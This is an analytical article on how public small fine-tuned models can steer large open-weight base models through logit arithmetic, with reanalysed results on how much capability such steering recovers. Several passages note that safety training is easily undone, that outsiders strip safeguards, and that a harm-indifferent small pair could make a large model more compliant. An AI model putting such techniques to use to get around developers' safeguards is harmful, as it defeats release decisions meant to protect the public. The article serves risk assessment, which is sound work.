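# Counterfactual uplift from public fine-tuned derivatives of open-weight models

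## Models, derivatives and the question of uplift

In discussions of AI safety, counterfactual uplift is the difference between what people can do once a model is public and what they could have done without it. This difference is hard to determine for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because people also modify them. They train a published model further on examples they choose, producing a derivative, and often post it for others to download. People can also combine models. For example, a user can run two small models beside a large one and use the difference between the small ones to steer the large one's output. The public may therefore have access to more capability than any single published model offers. How much more is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on what people are assumed to have been able to do without the release.

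### Weights, tokens and tuning

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what might come next. The result depends on the model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. A current model has billions of weights. Training sets them by running the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights when the predictions are off.

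A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and at every step it gives each one a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 2 to the last logit would raise that token's probability to 42%, equal to the first token's. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

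Anyone who can alter a model's logits can alter what it writes without changing its weights. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this, called proxy-tuning, which adds the logit difference between a small tuned model and its untuned original to a larger model's logits.

Developers train in two main stages. Pretraining is the expensive one. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues, and it produces a base model. A base model has absorbed a great deal but is awkward to use, since all it does is continue text. Liu and colleagues gave one, Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, a word problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The base model's whole answer was "$16". (She makes $18.)

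Fine-tuning is further training, after pretraining, that adapts the base model to a behaviour, a task or a subject. It uses either worked examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. It needs far less computing power than pretraining, and sometimes very little data. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated with a stronger model.

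### Why models come in families

Developers often publish the same kind of model in several sizes, mostly because users have different hardware. Mistral AI, a French company, released a model with 675 billion total parameters in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open source AI model*. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights alone take up about 1,350 gigabytes. The smallest model in the same launch has 3 billion parameters, which take up about 6 gigabytes. According to Mistral AI's *Ministral 3 3B Base 2512* page, a single data-centre chip is enough for the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. Small models also suit people who cannot send data to an outside server or have no reliable connection to one.

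Each of Mistral AI's three small sizes (the third has 14 billion parameters) comes as a base model, an "instruct" model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a "reasoning" model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The company publishes the base versions so that other people can tune them, and its *Ministral 3* page marks them as "used for fine-tuning". As a side effect, anyone can download a small tuned model together with the exact model it started from, which is the small pair that proxy-tuning needs.

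### The case in question

Suppose a developer publishes a large base model but withholds the tuned version, and also publishes a small base model and its tuned version. How much of the withheld model's behaviour can a user still reproduce from the published models?

This arrangement is plausible. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, observed in its report on models with widely available weights that a developer can leave a base model open and build a closed consumer product on top of it. Mistral AI's launch of *Mistral 3* came close to this for a while, though because of timing and not, as far as the announcement shows, as a safety measure. The announcement offered the large model in base and instruct versions and described a large reasoning version as "coming soon", while the small reasoning models and their bases were already out. The European Open Source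 AI Index (2026, version of 9 April) lists the large base and instruct weights as public. Somebody who wanted a large Mistral reasoning model at launch could therefore have tried steering the large base model with any of three small pairs of base and reasoning models. Steering might not have worked on these particular models, because the basic method requires the large and small models to share a vocabulary.

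The small pair can also come from somebody else. Liu and colleagues used both kinds of pair. For general instruction-following, they used Meta's own 7-billion-parameter chat model and its base, which Meta had released alongside the larger Llama 2 models. For trivia questions, they had no suitable tuned model, so they trained Meta's small base model on 88,000 question-and-answer examples and paired the result with the untuned base.

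The difference in origin matters a great deal for release decisions. A developer knows what it has published and can test the combinations before it adds another model to the family, but it cannot foresee what others will do. Third parties can tune a model for purposes its developer never considered, even years later, when the developer can no longer recall the weights. Skill is also less of a barrier than it looks. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary users need not modify anything themselves, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone. The small pair also doesn't have to belong to the same family as the large model, as long as the vocabularies match.

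### What fine-tuning changes

"Tuned behaviour" covers several rather different things, and they do not matter equally for uplift.

Some of what fine-tuning changes is the style of a model's answers and its willingness to comply with requests. Liu and colleagues tuned a small model on maths solutions that all put four hash signs before the final answer. When they used it to steer larger models, at least 99.7% of the larger models' answers followed that format, though nobody had trained those models on it. Willingness is also fairly shallow. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training.

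Fine-tuning can also improve a model's skill at using knowledge it already has, as in the duck-egg problem. The Llama 2 base model presumably knew all the arithmetic it needed, and when Liu and colleagues steered it with the small chat pair, it worked through the subtraction line by line and arrived at $18. This could also be called a change in style, since the model was now writing out its steps, and the boundary between skill and style is blurry.

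Fine-tuning can also add new knowledge, meaning facts or material that the large model's pretraining did not include. Liu and colleagues used a pair of small models, one tuned and one untuned, to improve the accuracy of GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, on questions about recent events. Any facts that GPT-3.5 lacked must have come from the small tuned model.

In this last case, a dangerous fact in a public small model is already public, and a user can ask the small model for it. Steering adds something only where the large model can do more with the fact than the small one can. For style and willingness, the valuable part is in the large base model, and the small pair only makes it easier to access. The uplift then depends on how hard that part was to access before, and for willingness it was often not very hard.

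### Marginal risk and release thresholds

Researchers measure uplift most directly by testing people. An uplift study, as Bengio and colleagues define it, compares how well people do a task with an AI model and with some baseline, such as the internet without AI. Scores on automated tests are a cheaper but imperfect substitute.

Marginal risk applies the same subtraction to harm. Bengio and colleagues define it as how much a release "counterfactually increases" risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. The NTIA defines it more narrowly, counting a risk as marginal only if it is greater with public weights than with closed ones, exceeds the risk from other technologies and lesser AI models, and comes from future releases and adds to the risk from weights already in circulation. Its example of a lesser model is one with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The models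 that Liu and colleagues used for steering have 7 billion, so under this definition they are part of the baseline for measuring risk.

A known weakness of the concept is that the baseline moves, because each released model becomes part of what the next is judged against. Bengio and colleagues warn that increases in risk can add up to a substantial one even if each seems acceptable. The NTIA denies that the availability of equally unsafe models makes an unsafe release wise.

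A release threshold is a stated level of capability, risk or computing power at which a developer or a law restricts a release or attaches duties to it. Both the level and what is compared with it matter. Tse and colleagues would judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning, which is stricter than judging it as released. But a test that starts from one developer's weights can miss what those weights can do when used with someone else's.

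### Two yardsticks

Four scores on the same test are enough to describe a steering experiment. B is the score of the large base model, and T is the score of that model after direct fine-tuning, the version a developer might withhold. C is the score of the steered model, and P is the best score that any single public part reaches by itself. P is usually the score of the small tuned model.

Liu and colleagues report the "gap closed":

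gap closed = (C − B) / (T − B)

It measures how far steering moves the large model from its untuned state towards its tuned one. For uplift the more telling figure starts from P, since a user who already has the small tuned model gains only what steering adds to it:

share of the remaining distance gained = (C − P) / (T − P)

The two can differ completely. The scores below are from Liu and colleagues, and the percentages are calculated from them. TriviaQA tests trivia knowledge. CodexEval is a programming test, scored by how often at least one of ten attempts works. The sizes listed are for the large model, and the tuned small model always has 7 billion parameters.

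| Test and size | B | P | C | T | Gap closed | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 13 billion | 36.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 84% | 3% |
| TriviaQA, 70 billion | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | 95% |
| CodexEval, 13 billion | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 71% | −33% |

In the top row, steering closes 84% of the gap, but the small tuned model closes about as much on its own, since (55.8 − 36.8) / (59.5 − 36.8) is also 84%. Steering raises the score only from 55.8 to 55.9, so the 84% is not evidence that steering nearly reproduces the withheld model. On the programming test, steering gives a worse result than the small code model alone.

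If s is the share of the gap that the best public part covers on its own, (P − B) / (T − B), and r is the share of the remaining gap that is gained, then the total gap closed is s + (1 − s)r. When s is large, the total is large whatever the value of r. This happens whenever the base model does badly and the small tuned model does nearly as well as the large tuned one, which is fairly common. Base models lose many points because of the form of their answers. TriviaQA, for instance, counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches an accepted one, so a base model may lose the point by giving the right name in a longer sentence. A small tuned model has learned the expected form, so it gains those points.

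A gain can be real even when the gap closed is high, as the middle row shows. The steered 70-billion-parameter model scores 6.9 points higher than the small one and nearly matches the directly tuned version.

The second yardstick becomes unstable when T is close to P and meaningless when T is below P. On one test of truthful answers, Liu and colleagues' small chat model scored 81.3 (P), the steered 70-billion-parameter model 85.1 (C) and the directly tuned one 79.6 (T). The formula gives about −2.2, even though the steered model outscored the small one. In such cases the difference C − P, here 3.8 points, is the better figure.

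Both ratios also use T as the goal, as if only the developer could reach it. Where the large base model is public, a user with enough money and expertise can fine-tune it directly and skip the steering. Tse and colleagues expect that few besides well-resourced actors can do this for the largest models.

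## Theory: why a difference learned at small scale can carry over

At each step of proxy-tuning, the large base model and the small pair score the same text, and the probabilities of the next token are

softmax[ large base logits + a × (small tuned logits − small base logits) ]

The number a sets the strength of the steering. At a = 0 the large base model runs as usual, and at a = 1 the whole difference applies. After picking each token, the program appends it to the text for all three models, so the small pair always scores continuations of what the steered model has written.

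This arithmetic isn't guaranteed to give a useful result, because the difference comes from fine-tuning a small model, and a large model might have needed a different change.

### One step with three tokens

We can reuse the large base model from the earlier softmax example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and add a small pair. The percentages are rounded.

| Model | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
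| Large base | 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| Small base | 1, 0, 0 | 58%, 21%, 21% |
| Small tuned | 0, 2, 0 | 11%, 79%, 11% |
| Steered, a = 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 11%, 84%, 4% |

Fine-tuning lowered the small model's first logit by 1, raised its second by 2 and left the third unchanged. Adding these changes, (−1, 2, 0), to the large model's logits, (2, 1, 0), gives (1, 3, 0), which raises the second token's probability from 24% to 84%.

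Liu and colleagues point out that the same sum can be regrouped as the small tuned logits plus (large base logits − small base logits). In this reading, a small tuned model is corrected by whatever the larger model gained from its pretraining. Here the correction is (1, 1, 0), which lowers the third token's probability from 11% to 4% and leaves the odds between the other two the same as in the small tuned model.

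Steering changed the large base model's top-ranked token, but the small tuned model already ranked the second token highest. Steering can beat the small tuned model only if the correction from large-scale pretraining is big enough to change which token ranks highest. If the large model's first logit had been 5, the steered logits would have been (4, 3, 0), and the first token would have ranked highest instead.

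### From DExperts to proxy-tuning

The formula is older than proxy-tuning. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used it to keep GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from producing toxic text. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and called it the expert. They fine-tuned another on about 160,000 toxic comments, and called it the anti-expert. Then they added the difference between the two, with a = 2, to the logits of an unmodified GPT-2. In terms of probabilities, this amounts to

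steered ∝ base × (expert / anti-expert)^a

A token therefore does well only if the base model and the expert both find it likely and the anti-expert does not.

The size of the experts made little difference to toxicity. Without steering, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 52% of prompts. Steering cut this to 12% with the smallest experts and 13% with the largest, although the smallest experts gave less fluent text by an automatic measure. The GPT-2 experts also worked on a version of GPT-3, cutting the figure from 52% to 11%. This was early evidence that a difference learned in one model can be useful in another, at least for a simple attribute like toxicity.

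Proxy-tuning keeps the formula but uses the untuned small model as the anti-expert. In *DExperts*, the expert and anti-expert were both trained on online comments, so whatever is typical of online comments largely cancelled out and mostly toxicity remained. Subtracting an untuned model leaves everything that fine-tuning changed, including format, tone, willingness and skill. This makes the formula a possible substitute for fine-tuning in general, but it also requires assuming that much more carries over from small models to large ones.

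### Fine-tuning as a reward

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, arrived at the same formula from the theory of reinforcement learning. They call their version emulated fine-tuning. It starts from a standard account of what fine-tuning tries to achieve. For a prompt x and a whole answer y, let r(x, y) be a reward that measures how good the answer is. Fine-tuning looks for the model that maximises

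average reward − β × KL(tuned, base)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β is the price of moving. Without this penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. With it, the solution is

tuned(y | x) = base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

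r(x, y) / β = log[ tuned(y | x) / base(y | x) ] + log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which answers the reward favours. The log ratio of tuned to base probabilities therefore captures everything in the reward that distinguishes one answer from another, and Mitchell and colleagues call it an implicit reward. Anyone with both sets of weights can compute it without having the training data or knowing what the tuner was rewarding.

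To emulate fine-tuning at a larger size, one takes the implicit reward from the small pair and applies it to the large base model:

steered(y | x) ∝ large base(y | x) × small tuned(y | x) / small base(y | x)

In logarithms the multiplication and division become the addition and subtraction of the proxy-tuning formula. (Logits and log probabilities differ only by a constant at each step, and the softmax cancels it.)

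Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the intended effect with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model spreads its probability over his year of birth and two cities, because it has not learned what kind of answer the question needs. The small tuned model has learned to favour cities, but not which city is right. The ratio between their probabilities therefore raises cities over years but does little to separate one city from the other. The large base model has learned the birthplace, so applying the ratio to its probabilities gives the right city. Their experiments fit this explanation fairly well, since a larger base model mostly improved factual accuracy and larger-scale fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness.

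As Mitchell and colleagues note, every fine-tuned model is the solution to this problem for some reward, however it was trained. The framework therefore covers models tuned on worked examples as well as models tuned by reinforcement learning. But because the identity holds for any pair of models, it cannot be used to distinguish a good pair from a useless one. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, repeat the derivation and argue that it removes the need for an ad hoc assumption that fine-tuning acts linearly on logits. It would be fairer to say that it moves the assumption, since one still has to assume that the small pair's reward is the right one for the large model.

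### When steering is exact

A model's tuned logits are its base logits plus the difference between tuned and base. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains that proxy-tuning replaces the large model's difference with the difference between the small tuned and base models. With a = 1, steering therefore reproduces the directly tuned model exactly if, in each context, the log ratio of tuned to base is the same at both sizes for every token, up to a constant, since adding one number to all the logits does not change the softmax. In the three-token example, an exact match would require direct fine-tuning to shift the large model's logits by (−1, 2, 0), or by those values plus a constant, such as (4, 7, 5).

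Making a adjustable loosens the condition slightly. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) states that if the relation between the two large models is linear in the logits, some combination of a and a small pair will recover the target perfectly, and that otherwise no combination will. For nonlinear relations, the paper also tests a cruder rule that bans the k tokens the small pair's difference penalizes most. The ban uses only the order of the differences, so errors in their size don't matter unless they change that order, but it can't make one permitted token more likely relative to another.

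Real models won't meet the condition exactly, so it matters how close they come. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this fairly directly on Qwen-2.5, a model family published in several sizes, with public versions tuned by reinforcement learning on maths. It computed the tuned-minus-base difference at every token of 50 solutions written by the tuned 32-billion-parameter model, using model pairs of several sizes. It then measured the cosine similarity of these differences across sizes, meaning how nearly they point in the same direction. The more similar the differences at two sizes, the more of the gap steering closed.

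That is what the theory predicts, though the measure is imperfect. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of a difference, which is reasonable because *a* can correct for it. But it is affected by constants that don't change the output, and it gives no extra weight to the few tokens that could plausibly come next. A handful of model sizes also yields few pairs to compare, so the correlation is only suggestive.

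Ouyang and colleagues also propose a reason the differences might match. They fed solutions from tuned models to untuned ones, one token at a time, and the untuned model's top choice was the actual next token more than 95% of the time at each of three sizes. The exceptions were mostly tokens that begin a check, a correction or a new approach. If fine-tuning mainly teaches a model when to write "wait" or "let's check", a small model may learn that about as well as a large one. This seems plausible for reinforcement learning on maths, but there is no reason to expect the same of fine-tuning that teaches new facts.

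A small pair can also be useful when it is bad at the task. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), a study of how training data affects models at different scales, found that small models' predictions can correlate strongly with large models' predictions on tests where the small models do no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues' small pair improved GPT-3.5's answers about recent events, although both small models scored well below GPT-3.5. Neither finding comes close to showing that log ratios are equal at every token, but they do mean that a pair's low scores are not enough to rule it out.

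### Normalising one token at a time

The reward derivation applies to whole answers, but a language model writes one token at a time. Turning the steered scores into probabilities for whole answers would require adding them up over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 possible answers of 100 tokens. Mitchell and colleagues instead make the probabilities sum to 1 at each token, as the softmax in the proxy-tuning formula does.

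If the small base model is used in place of the large model, this introduces no error, because the scores already sum to 1 at every step. When the models differ in size, it can introduce error, because each token is chosen without considering how well the large model could continue from there.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model can start a maths problem by a short route or a long one, and that fine-tuning with a reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by ten. The small base model gets the short route right 30% of the time and the long route 10% of the time. Fine-tuning then weights the short route by 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 and the long one by 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which roughly halves the odds of the long route. The large base model gets the short route right 50% of the time and the long route 80% of the time. Fine-tuning it directly would weight the routes by 5.5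 and 8.2, which would raise the odds of the long route by about half.

If the large base model starts out choosing each route half the time, direct fine-tuning would make it choose the long route 60% of the time. Steering would make it choose the long route 34% of the time, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged.

The reward is identical at both sizes in this example, so a shared reward is not enough. The two base models must also have the same relative chances of finishing well from each possible next token. That becomes less likely the more they differ in ability.

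### How strongly to steer

The derivation also shows how to interpret a. Suppose the small model's tuner used penalty β_small, and a developer tuning the large model with the same reward would have used β_large. The small pair's log ratio is then the reward divided by β_small (up to a constant), and the right setting is a = β_small / β_large. Values above 1 imitate a developer who lets the large model move further from its base. When the penalties are equal, a is 1, the value Liu and colleagues used in their main proxy-tuning experiments.

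In practice, a = 1 is a decent default but not always the best value. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 1.5 on competition maths problems and did best at 1. Ouyang and colleagues got reasonable results from 0.3 to 1.5, with a peak at 0.5. Sometimes the best value depends on what the user wants. When Liu and colleagues varied a from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, a test built from misleading questions, the share of truthful answers kept rising with a, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. They suspect that heavier steering makes the model decline to answer more often, which counts as truthful but not informative.

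Very high values of *a* cause a different problem. *ProxyThinker* (2025), which applies the method to models that reason about images, reports that performance drifts towards that of the small tuned model as *a* approaches 1.5, and treats the small model as the limiting case of infinite *a*. This may describe the scores correctly, but it isn't the mathematical limit of the formula. As *a* grows without bound, all the probability goes to the token that fine-tuning raised by the largest factor, which may be one the small tuned model rarely picks. For example, a token that went from 0.01% to 1%, a 100-fold increase, would be chosen over one that went from 50% to 90%, a 1.8-fold increase.

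The same problem exists in a milder form at a = 1. Small models estimate the probabilities of rare tokens badly, and dividing one bad estimate by another can produce a very large ratio. In *DExperts*, Liu and colleagues dealt with this by first discarding all but the base model's most likely tokens. This is safe but restrictive, because it stops the pair from introducing anything the base model would never have written, such as an unfamiliar answer format. Mitchell and colleagues tried a gentler filter that keeps unlikely tokens but stops the large model from boosting them. At its mildest setting, it reduced factual errors per answer only from 0.300 to 0.289, and at stricter settings errors rose to about 0.35.

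### Where steering should fail

The difference contains only what fine-tuning changed in the small model. If the small model can't learn a fact or technique in the training examples, its tuned and untuned logits will be about the same wherever that fact or technique matters. The steered model will then behave much like the large base model, even though direct fine-tuning might have taught it to the large model. Steering should therefore work best where fine-tuning brings out abilities the large model already has, and worst where fine-tuning adds a lot of new material.

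The programming result fits this. A steered 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the small code model alone. The small model had already been extensively further trained on code, and Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining adds little to a model specialised in this way.

Zhang and colleagues describe a failure in which a steered model picked up persistence from the small pair but not the idea it needed to solve the problem. They gave the model a geometry problem about a family of line segments, which is easy once one sees that the answer lies where a segment touches the curve bounding the whole family. The model set up the equations correctly but missed this. It then derived the same condition in different words for more than 1,000 tokens before guessing.

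A large difference in ability between the small pair and the larger model should also hurt transfer, for the reason the two-route example gives. Ouyang and colleagues found that the same 7-billion-parameter pair closed a larger share of the gap for a 14-billion-parameter model than for a 32-billion-parameter one, and they suggest that the mismatch in capability is the cause. Using a bigger pair helps, as Zhang and colleagues found when they replaced a 1.5-billion-parameter guide with a 7-billion-parameter one and got much larger gains on a 32-billion-parameter model. But a bigger tuned model also scores higher on its own, so the gain over the best public part may not grow at the same rate.

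The basic method also fails without a shared vocabulary, because adding logits is meaningless if token 5,000 is "cat" for one model and "the" for another. Zhang and colleagues get around this by matching each token in one vocabulary to the token in the other with the smallest edit distance, which is the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other. They compute this mapping once, before generating text. With it, they used a small Qwen pair to improve the maths scores of large models from three other families.

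This is only a partial remedy, because tokens with similar spellings can mean different things, and two models may split the same word in different places. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* avoids the matching problem by having the models predict bytes, which computers use to store all text. In its experiments, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, which then consistently outscored both the unsteered base model and the small tuned model. A developer therefore can't count on an unusual vocabulary to keep other publishers' small pairs from working on its model.

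### What steering costs to run

Steering runs two small models alongside the large one. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so two models with s parameters each add a fraction 2s / L to the computation of a large model with L parameters. For a 32-billion-parameter model, two 1.5-billion-parameter models add about 9%, and two 14-billion-parameter models add about 88%. The two 7-billion-parameter models in Liu and colleagues' experiments add 20% to a 70-billion-parameter model and 108% to a 13-billion-parameter model.

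Measured slowdowns were larger. Zhang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model slowed from 10.1 tokens per second to 7.6 with the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, so each token took about 33% longer. Liu and colleagues found that steered models took about 1.5 times as long as directly tuned ones at 70 billion parameters and 2.4 times as long at 13 billion. Both teams attribute the slowdown mostly to software that ran the three models one after another. In a pilot test, Liu and colleagues ran them at the same time on three chips, and the steered model was about as fast as a tuned one.

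For many users, the more important comparison is with the hardware needed for training. Zhang and colleagues' three models fitted on the same two 46-gigabyte chips as the large model alone, whereas they estimate that fully fine-tuning the large model would take eight 80-gigabyte chips. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that their method, including training the small model, needs up to 50% less chip memory than reinforcement learning on the large model. Someone who downloads a finished pair saves much more, because the publisher has already trained the small model.

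Speculative decoding can recover much of the lost speed. In Mitchell and colleagues' version, the small tuned model writes a block of several tokens alone. The large and small base models then process the whole block in one pass, which is much faster than going token by token, and the program works out what the steered model would have chosen at each position. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement and continues from there. The text is the same as with ordinary steering. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with a 7-billion-parameter pair, blocks of eight tokens raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second on one set of questions. The directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model ran at 9.3 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

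The speed-up is possible only because the small tuned model and the steered model agree on most tokens. In an answer about the calories in a cup of chopped cauliflower, Mitchell and colleagues found large shifts in probability at only a couple of places, one of them in the calorie figure. So most of a steered model's text may be what the small tuned model would have written anyway, and any gain over that model comes from a small number of tokens.

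## Experiments on instructions, code and single tasks

In the best-known result on proxy-tuning, Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that a pair of 7-billion-parameter models closed 88% of the gap between Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and the chat version that Meta had tuned directly. The 88% is an average of five very different scores, and the small chat model alone accounts for most of it.

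### The founding experiment

The small pair was Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model and its base, and Liu and colleagues used it to steer the Llama 2 base models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They ran four tests:

- AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, judged each answer against one from text-davinci-003, an older one, and the score is the share of comparisons won.
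- GSM has 1,319 arithmetic word problems, including the one about duck eggs.
- ToxiGen gives a model a list of hateful sentences about some group, and a classifier checks whether the model's continuation is toxic. Lower scores are better.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that often invite a popular misconception. The models took it once as multiple choice and once with free answers, which had to be both true and informative to count.

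None of the prompts contained worked examples, because the chat models had trouble following their format. This put the base models at a disadvantage. The 70-billion-parameter base model solved only 9.6% of the arithmetic problems and won 3.7% of its AlpacaFarm comparisons. When asked about actors who started on Broadway, the 13-billion-parameter base model repeated one line until it reached the length limit. Liu and colleagues mention other work in which a carefully written prompt made base models surprisingly competitive with tuned ones, so a determined user could probably have got better results from these models than the scores suggest.

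The table shows the 70-billion-parameter model's results on these tests and on the code and single-task tests below. As before, B is the large base model, P is the best public part (here always the small tuned model), C is the steered model and T is the directly tuned model. These four columns are from Liu and colleagues, and the last three are calculated from them.

| Test | Small pair | B | P | C | T | Gap closed | C − P | Share of remaining distance |
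|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | chat | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | +5.5 | 70% |
| GSM | chat | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | +9.0 | 31% |
| ToxiGen (lower is better) | chat | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 0.0 | – |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | chat | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | +3.3 | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, free answers | chat | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | +3.8 | – |
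| CodexEval | code | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% | +1.8 | 9% |
| DS-1000 | code | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% | −3.0 | −21% |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | +6.9 | 95% |
| GSM | arithmetic | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% | +13.3 | 49% |

Across the five chat rows, the steered model closes an average of 87% of the gap between the large base model and the large chat model, about one percentage point below the published figure. By the same measure, the 7-billion-parameter chat model closes 76% of the gap by itself, so steering adds about 11 percentage points over what someone would get by downloading only that model.

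Which yardstick one uses also changes the conclusion about scale. For the chat pair, the average gap closed was slightly lower at 70 billion parameters than at 13 billion, and on CodexEval it fell from 71% to 32%. But the gain over the small tuned model was larger at 70 billion parameters on every test with room for a gain. It rose from 0.9 points to 5.5 on AlpacaFarm, from 3.4 to 9.0 on GSM with the chat pair, and from 0.1 to 6.9 on TriviaQA. Judged by the gap closed, steering looks less effective on the bigger model, yet the bigger model is the one worth steering. (Several of the gains at 13 billion parameters are too small to distinguish from chance on tests of about 800 questions.)

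### Style and willingness

ToxiGen counts as 100% in the average but is no evidence of uplift, because the small chat model already produced no toxic continuations and the large model could not improve on that. AlpacaFarm is nearly as saturated, with only 7.9 points separating the small chat model from the directly tuned 70-billion-parameter one. Steering recovered 5.5 of those points, which looks like a real gain, but the opponent was so weak that it's hard to tell how much better the answers were.

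Steering beat Meta's own tuning on free answers to TruthfulQA, which is why the figure there is 121%. The steered model's answers were true 92.3% of the time and informative 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.8% and 93.8% for the tuned 70-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning can damage knowledge from pretraining, and that steering may preserve it better because it doesn't change the weights.

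Steering may have preserved knowledge that tuning destroyed, but then it should also have helped the model pick the true answer from a list. On the multiple-choice version of the same test, the steered model scored only 59.2, against 68.3 for the tuned one. More cautious phrasing seems a likelier explanation, since an answer that calls something a common myth can count as both true and informative. Outright refusals can't account for much, because the steered model was only one point less informative.

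The experiment with different steering strengths fits this reading, since stronger steering eventually made answers more truthful but less informative. Users can adjust the strength for each task without training anything, so a drop in informativeness at one setting isn't inherent to the method. But when informativeness drops, a high truthfulness score may partly reflect noncommittal answers.

The TruthfulQA difference also came only partly from fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues gave the small chat model a preamble telling it to be helpful, respectful and honest, which they found dramatically improved chat models' scores. They didn't give it to the two base models, so the logit difference included the effects of both the prompt and the tuning.

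*CoSteer* (2025) uses no fine-tuning. It runs one small model twice, with and without private information about the user, and uses the difference to steer a large model that never receives the information. The paper reports better results than conventional baselines on personalised writing and on matching users' stated preferences. So for some changes of style, a small model and a suitable prompt can replace a fine-tuned derivative.

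Willingness can be adjusted in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, one only for helpfulness and one only for harmlessness, and blended their differences from the base model in varying proportions. They used the blends to steer the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter base models, and GPT-4 graded the answers. At the same rate of harmful answers, the larger model was more helpful.

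This suggests that a small model tuned with no regard for harm could make a large one more compliant. But most of the test prompts were everyday chatbot requests, and base models have little safety training to undo.

### Arithmetic and trivia

With the chat pair, arithmetic has the lowest gap closed of the five scores (53%) but the largest gain over the small model (9.0 points). It also has the widest difference between the steered model, which scored 32.0, and the directly tuned model, which scored 51.8. If Meta had withheld its 70-billion-parameter chat model, this pair would not have come close to replacing it for arithmetic.

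A user who cares about one kind of task can train a better pair for it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the small base model on 7,473 GSM problems with worked solutions, which took 2 hours and 35 minutes on four data-centre chips. The resulting model scored 40.6 by itself, compared with 32.0 for the 70-billion-parameter model with the chat pair.

Publishing this one cheap derivative would therefore eliminate the 9-point gain from steering with the chat pair, because the best public part would then outscore the steered model. But the new model also makes a better pair, with which the steered 70-billion-parameter model scored 53.9, 13.3 points above the new best part. A measurement of uplift can thus become too high or too low as other people publish derivatives.

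On trivia, the steered model nearly matched the directly tuned one, partly because the direct tuning had worked poorly. Liu and colleagues also tried LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training small matrices added to each layer. On TriviaQA, LoRA brought the 70-billion-parameter model to 75.3, compared with 63.1 for full fine-tuning. With 75.3 as the target, the share of the gap closed drops from 98% to 58%, and the share of the remaining distance gained drops from 95% to 35%.

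The gain of 6.9 points over the small model doesn't depend on this target, but it could shrink too, because a LoRA version of the 7-billion-parameter model might also have beaten the fully tuned one. Liu and colleagues don't report such a model. On GSM, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at both sizes, so this problem doesn't affect the arithmetic figures.

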